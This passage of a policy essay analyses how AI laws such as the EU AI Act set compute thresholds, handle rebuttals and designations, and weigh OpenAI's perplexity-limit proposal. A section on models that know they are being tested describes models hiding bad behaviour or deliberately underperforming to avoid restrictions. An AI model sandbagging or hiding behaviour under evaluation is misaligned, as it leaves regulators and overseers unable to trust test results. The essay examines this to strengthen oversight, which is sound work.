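Rebuttal looks much better once a threshold is outdated. Suppose ordinary models now use so much compute that 60 harmless models exceed the threshold instead of 5, while the number of dangerous ones is still 15. The same procedure, with the same 10% error rate, now has a benefit of 36 and a harm of 15. The AI Act may be heading towards this situation, since its threshold has stayed at 10^25 operations while training runs have grown.

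Rebuttal is also worthwhile if a missed danger is less serious. With the original 20 models above the threshold, it breaks even when a missed danger is exactly twice as harmful as a needless burden. If a missed danger is 100 times as harmful, rebuttal must free no more than 0.2% of the dangerous models to break even.

A careful rebuttal procedure can also make a lower threshold worthwhile. Suppose lowering the threshold covers 40 more models, of which only 2 are dangerous. Without rebuttal, the total loss rises from 45 to 63 because the rule now burdens 43 harmless models. If a rebuttal procedure exempts 60% of the harmless models and 2% of the dangerous ones, the loss falls to about 41. The lower threshold is an improvement only if the procedure wrongly exempts less than about 4.6% of the dangerous models.

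Designation remains worthwhile with far more mistakes. If the regulator finds half the dangerous models, it can wrongly designate up to about 26% of the harmless ones before the harm outweighs the benefit. But the benefit depends on the regulator using the power in time. If each designation came halfway through the period in which a model mattered, the total would be about 36 instead of 26.5. The example also leaves out the cost of staff and lawyers, which would reduce the net benefit of both devices.

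#### How convincing should the evidence be?

The harm done by each kind of error also implies a standard of proof. If failing to safeguard a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as burdening a safe one, a regulator that wants to minimize expected harm should leave a model without safeguards only when the chance that it is dangerous is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

In the example, a model above the threshold has a 75% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 3 to 1. To bring the odds down to 1 to 10, the developer needs evidence that is 30 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. A model below the threshold has a 5% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. To raise those odds to 1 to 10, the regulator needs evidence that is 1.9 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a harmless one.

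This suggests a demanding standard of proof for rebuttal and a low one for designation. A court would probably resist the low standard, since the regulator would be imposing duties on a named company whose model is more likely than not to be harmless. A legislature could answer that objection by letting weak evidence trigger only a light duty, such as cooperating with government tests, and requiring stronger evidence for heavier duties.

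### Why tests rarely prove that a model is harmless

Evidence as strong as 30 to 1 is hard to get from AI tests. One working cyberattack shows that a model can write them, but a failed attempt may be due to a poor prompt, missing tools or too little time rather than a lack of ability. Outside testers with limited access can easily miss an ability that users later find.

Repeating the test gives only limited assurance. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes, or more if they prompted the model better than the testers did.

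Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, warned in a 2025 call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play in companies' safety commitments. Under these commitments, a company adds safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A rebuttal requires even more from the evaluations, because the developer is using them to show that a model lacks an ability.

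Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. GPT-3 had the best score in 2020, with 43.9%. Four years later GPT-4o reached 88.7%, but GPT-4.1 then added only 1.5 points. That left it close to the practical maximum of about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Companies then stopped reporting their scores. A developer could not use such a test to show that its model trails the leaders, since a mediocre model and an excellent one would get nearly the same score. A new test that every model fails has the same problem. The developer needs a test of medium difficulty, and a regulator that named one in its rules would have to replace it every year or two.

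#### Later improvement

A rebuttal describes a model on a particular date, but developers can keep improving it afterward. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this kind of progress in 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He compared their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, holding constant the quality of the underlying model before its final training. Scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall.

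Suppose a developer wins an exemption because its model is 10 points behind the frontier. If better final training improves the model at Ivanov's rate, it will reach the old frontier in about 17 months. If the best open models keep gaining 13.3 points a year, they will be about 19 points ahead of it by then. Ivanov's trend comes from comparing different models, so any one model might improve faster or slower.

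The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time, so this developer's case would have become stronger under it, even though its model could now do what had justified safeguards for others 17 months earlier. This comparison makes sense for dangers that society learns to handle, for example by patching the software flaws that older models could find, but less sense for help with biological weapons, which does not become safer because a competitor's model is better at it. A legislature could let exemptions expire after, say, a year, and judge some dangerous abilities against a fixed level.

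#### Models that know they are being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects future models to show "further increases in evaluation and training awareness", and he expects today's main methods of checking models' alignment to get worse (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

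A model tested for a rebuttal might hide bad behavior, or it might do badly on purpose if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Developers usually want to know about deliberate underperformance because it makes their product look weak. In a rebuttal, however, an artificially low score helps the developer, so the regulator cannot count on the developer to look for the cause.

#### Who has the evidence

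Developers know what their models were trained on, which tests they ran and which results they left out. They also have models that nobody outside the company has seen. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the best figure Anthropic published on its models' progress in December 2026 belonged to an unreleased system it used internally.

One good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that, if the regulator bore it, the developer could win by withholding information. But a developer that bears the burden can still choose what to submit, so the regulator should at least require every relevant test result, including the unfavorable ones, and enough access to run its own tests. Those tests could include extra training to bring out hidden abilities, as three forecasters at the AI Futures Project suggest in another context (Larsen, Lifland and Westover,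 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

Developers will probably make the most convincing rebuttals when their models are far behind on everything, even after independent testers have tried to get the best performance out of them. A developer whose model is slightly behind on a few benchmarks has little chance of getting close to 30 to 1.

### Staying under a compute threshold

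A developer that would struggle to rebut the presumption may try to avoid triggering it by getting the same capability with less of the compute that counts toward the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to do this and proposes a correction for each.

| Method | How it works | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer gives a model below the threshold a lot of further training | Count the further training if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
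| Reuse | A new model learns from an existing one, for example by distillation | Allow for a saving of up to about 10 times |
| Expansion | The developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
| Inference | The model uses much more compute each time it answers | Allow for a saving of about 100 times if it uses 100 to 1,000 times more than the efficient amount |

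The fine-tuning gap was mainly a problem in President Biden's executive order, which did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and California both count later training by the same developer. The 15% figure comes from evidence that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement in a language model's performance, of about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. The European Commission is more lenient toward other companies that modify a model, which become providers only once they use a third of the original compute.

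Distillation remains a gap in the EU's rules because the Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out the parent model's compute. Under the proposed correction, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could count as having used 2 × 10^25 and come under the presumption.

However, the corrections are too imprecise to work well as fixed rules. Suppose a developer expands a small model using 6 × 10^24 operations in total. If expansion saved 20%, training without it would have taken 6 × 10^24 / 0.8, or 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. If it saved 76%, the figure would be 2.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

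Inference is harder still, because customers often decide how much of it to use. A hundredfold correction would also treat a model trained with just over 10^23 operations as if it had crossed 10^25, so many small models would come under the presumption. The figures are more useful for deciding which models below the threshold a regulator should examine for designation.

An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. This test would have caught more efficient models without anyone having to change the compute figure. It would also have made developers guess how their models would perform before training them, and the final version of the bill dropped it.

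Kaplan's figures on Claude's training compute suggest that leading models can fall below a threshold through ordinary efficiency gains, even if no one is trying to avoid the threshold.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure capability by perplexity

A measure that improves with better algorithms as well as with more compute would avoid part of this problem. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one called perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm, also known as the loss, is

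log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers are better. Developers take the measurement after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

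Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

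OpenAI's proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the AI Act does in a rebuttal. A developer rebutting the presumption under the Act is asking to drop the extra duties, so the Commission is right not to accept safeguards as a reason. Under the proposal, however, the developer would keep the safeguards and ask for permission to build something more capable. But the proposal sets no standard of proof, and the burden would mean very little if each company judged its own safeguards.

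#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that the loss was an excellent research tool but that using it to set a limit had three drawbacks.

A limit based on loss misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. In the figures Kaplan used, which Faisal reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a better loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit between those loss figures would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes a similar point about OpenAI's models from 2023 to late 2025, whose progress came almost entirely after pretraining.

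It is also easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that at once, but might miss a subtler change.

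Finally, a limit on pretraining would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, and Davidmanheim notes that this lowers its perplexity per token. This is probably the easiest problem to fix. Ivanov adjusted for it, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could test every company's models on the same text.

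#### Is it still worth having?

Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they expect people to spot the worst abuses and improve the standard. Ivanov's results suggest that, if they apply to the leading closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, with a range of 35% to 75% of the current speed. He says it is far from certain that they do apply to those models.

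Their larger worry is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held and then use them all at once when the limit rose. That would be a serious problem for OpenAI's design, because a developer might prove its safeguards were good enough for a small step and then take a much bigger one.

Kaplan notes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Under a hybrid trigger, a low loss is therefore decent evidence for designating a model that is below the compute threshold, but a high loss is weak evidence for a rebuttal, since later training may have made the model more capable or the developer may have raised the loss on purpose.

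Kaplan would add three measurements, verified by auditors working inside the companies: capability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers could also hold back on capability tests. This is harder once a model is on sale, because customers would find out what it can do, so the auditors would matter most for models that a company does not release.

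### Keeping the trigger current and fair

Even a good measure becomes outdated, and companies or politicians may influence the people who apply it. Hacker and colleagues cite critics of the Digital Services Act (DSA) who say that its open-ended list of risks leaves room for political pressure and for negotiation with platforms. Lawmakers can limit these problems in several ways, but each has weaknesses.

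**Scheduled revision** deals with outdated thresholds. California requires a recommendation every year, whereas the European Commission has to update its compute threshold only "when necessary" and can therefore delay. But regular reviews give companies regular opportunities to lobby, and the Federal Reserve's current review seems likely to loosen its rules. A formula is harder to lobby against, and the DSA uses one that ties its threshold to population. An AI law could tie its threshold to the performance of a named set of older models, as the SB 1047 draft did, though someone independent would still have to measure that performance.

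Deadlines make it harder for a regulator to stall, but only if missing one has consequences. The Commission's twelve-month target for the cloud investigations passed without any. If a regulator is late in deciding an AI rebuttal, it would be safer to keep the duties in place and let the developer ask a court to order a decision than to grant the exemption automatically. The error-cost example suggests that automatic exemption would exempt dangerous models at random whenever the regulator was short of staff.

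Publishing a regulator's reasons makes favoritism easier to see and could settle complaints like the one about Google's absence from the cloud investigations. But it also gives a company's lawyers something to attack, as when MetLife challenged its designation by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, so a regulator may become more cautious about designating anyone.

Expert alerts help when a regulator has overlooked a model or would prefer not to act. The EU's scientific panel would be more useful if a minority of its members could send an alert and the AI Office had to publish its response. Experts can have ties to AI companies, so their interests should be public.

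Third-party standing (the right of someone other than the regulated company to sue) lets courts review exemptions as well as designations. Without it, judges hear only complaints that the safeguards apply too broadly, and their rulings will tend to narrow the trigger over time. Opera could sue over Edge's exemption because it makes a competing browser, but the people at risk from a dangerous AI model may be no more affected than everyone else, which usually isn't enough for standing in EU courts.

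A legislature could instead give the scientific panel or qualified nonprofits the right to challenge an accepted rebuttal. Competitors might still use such groups to harass a rival, but this would do limited harm if the exemption stayed in force during the case. The Commission would also have to announce the rebuttals it accepts, or a nonprofit with standing might never learn of a decision it could challenge.
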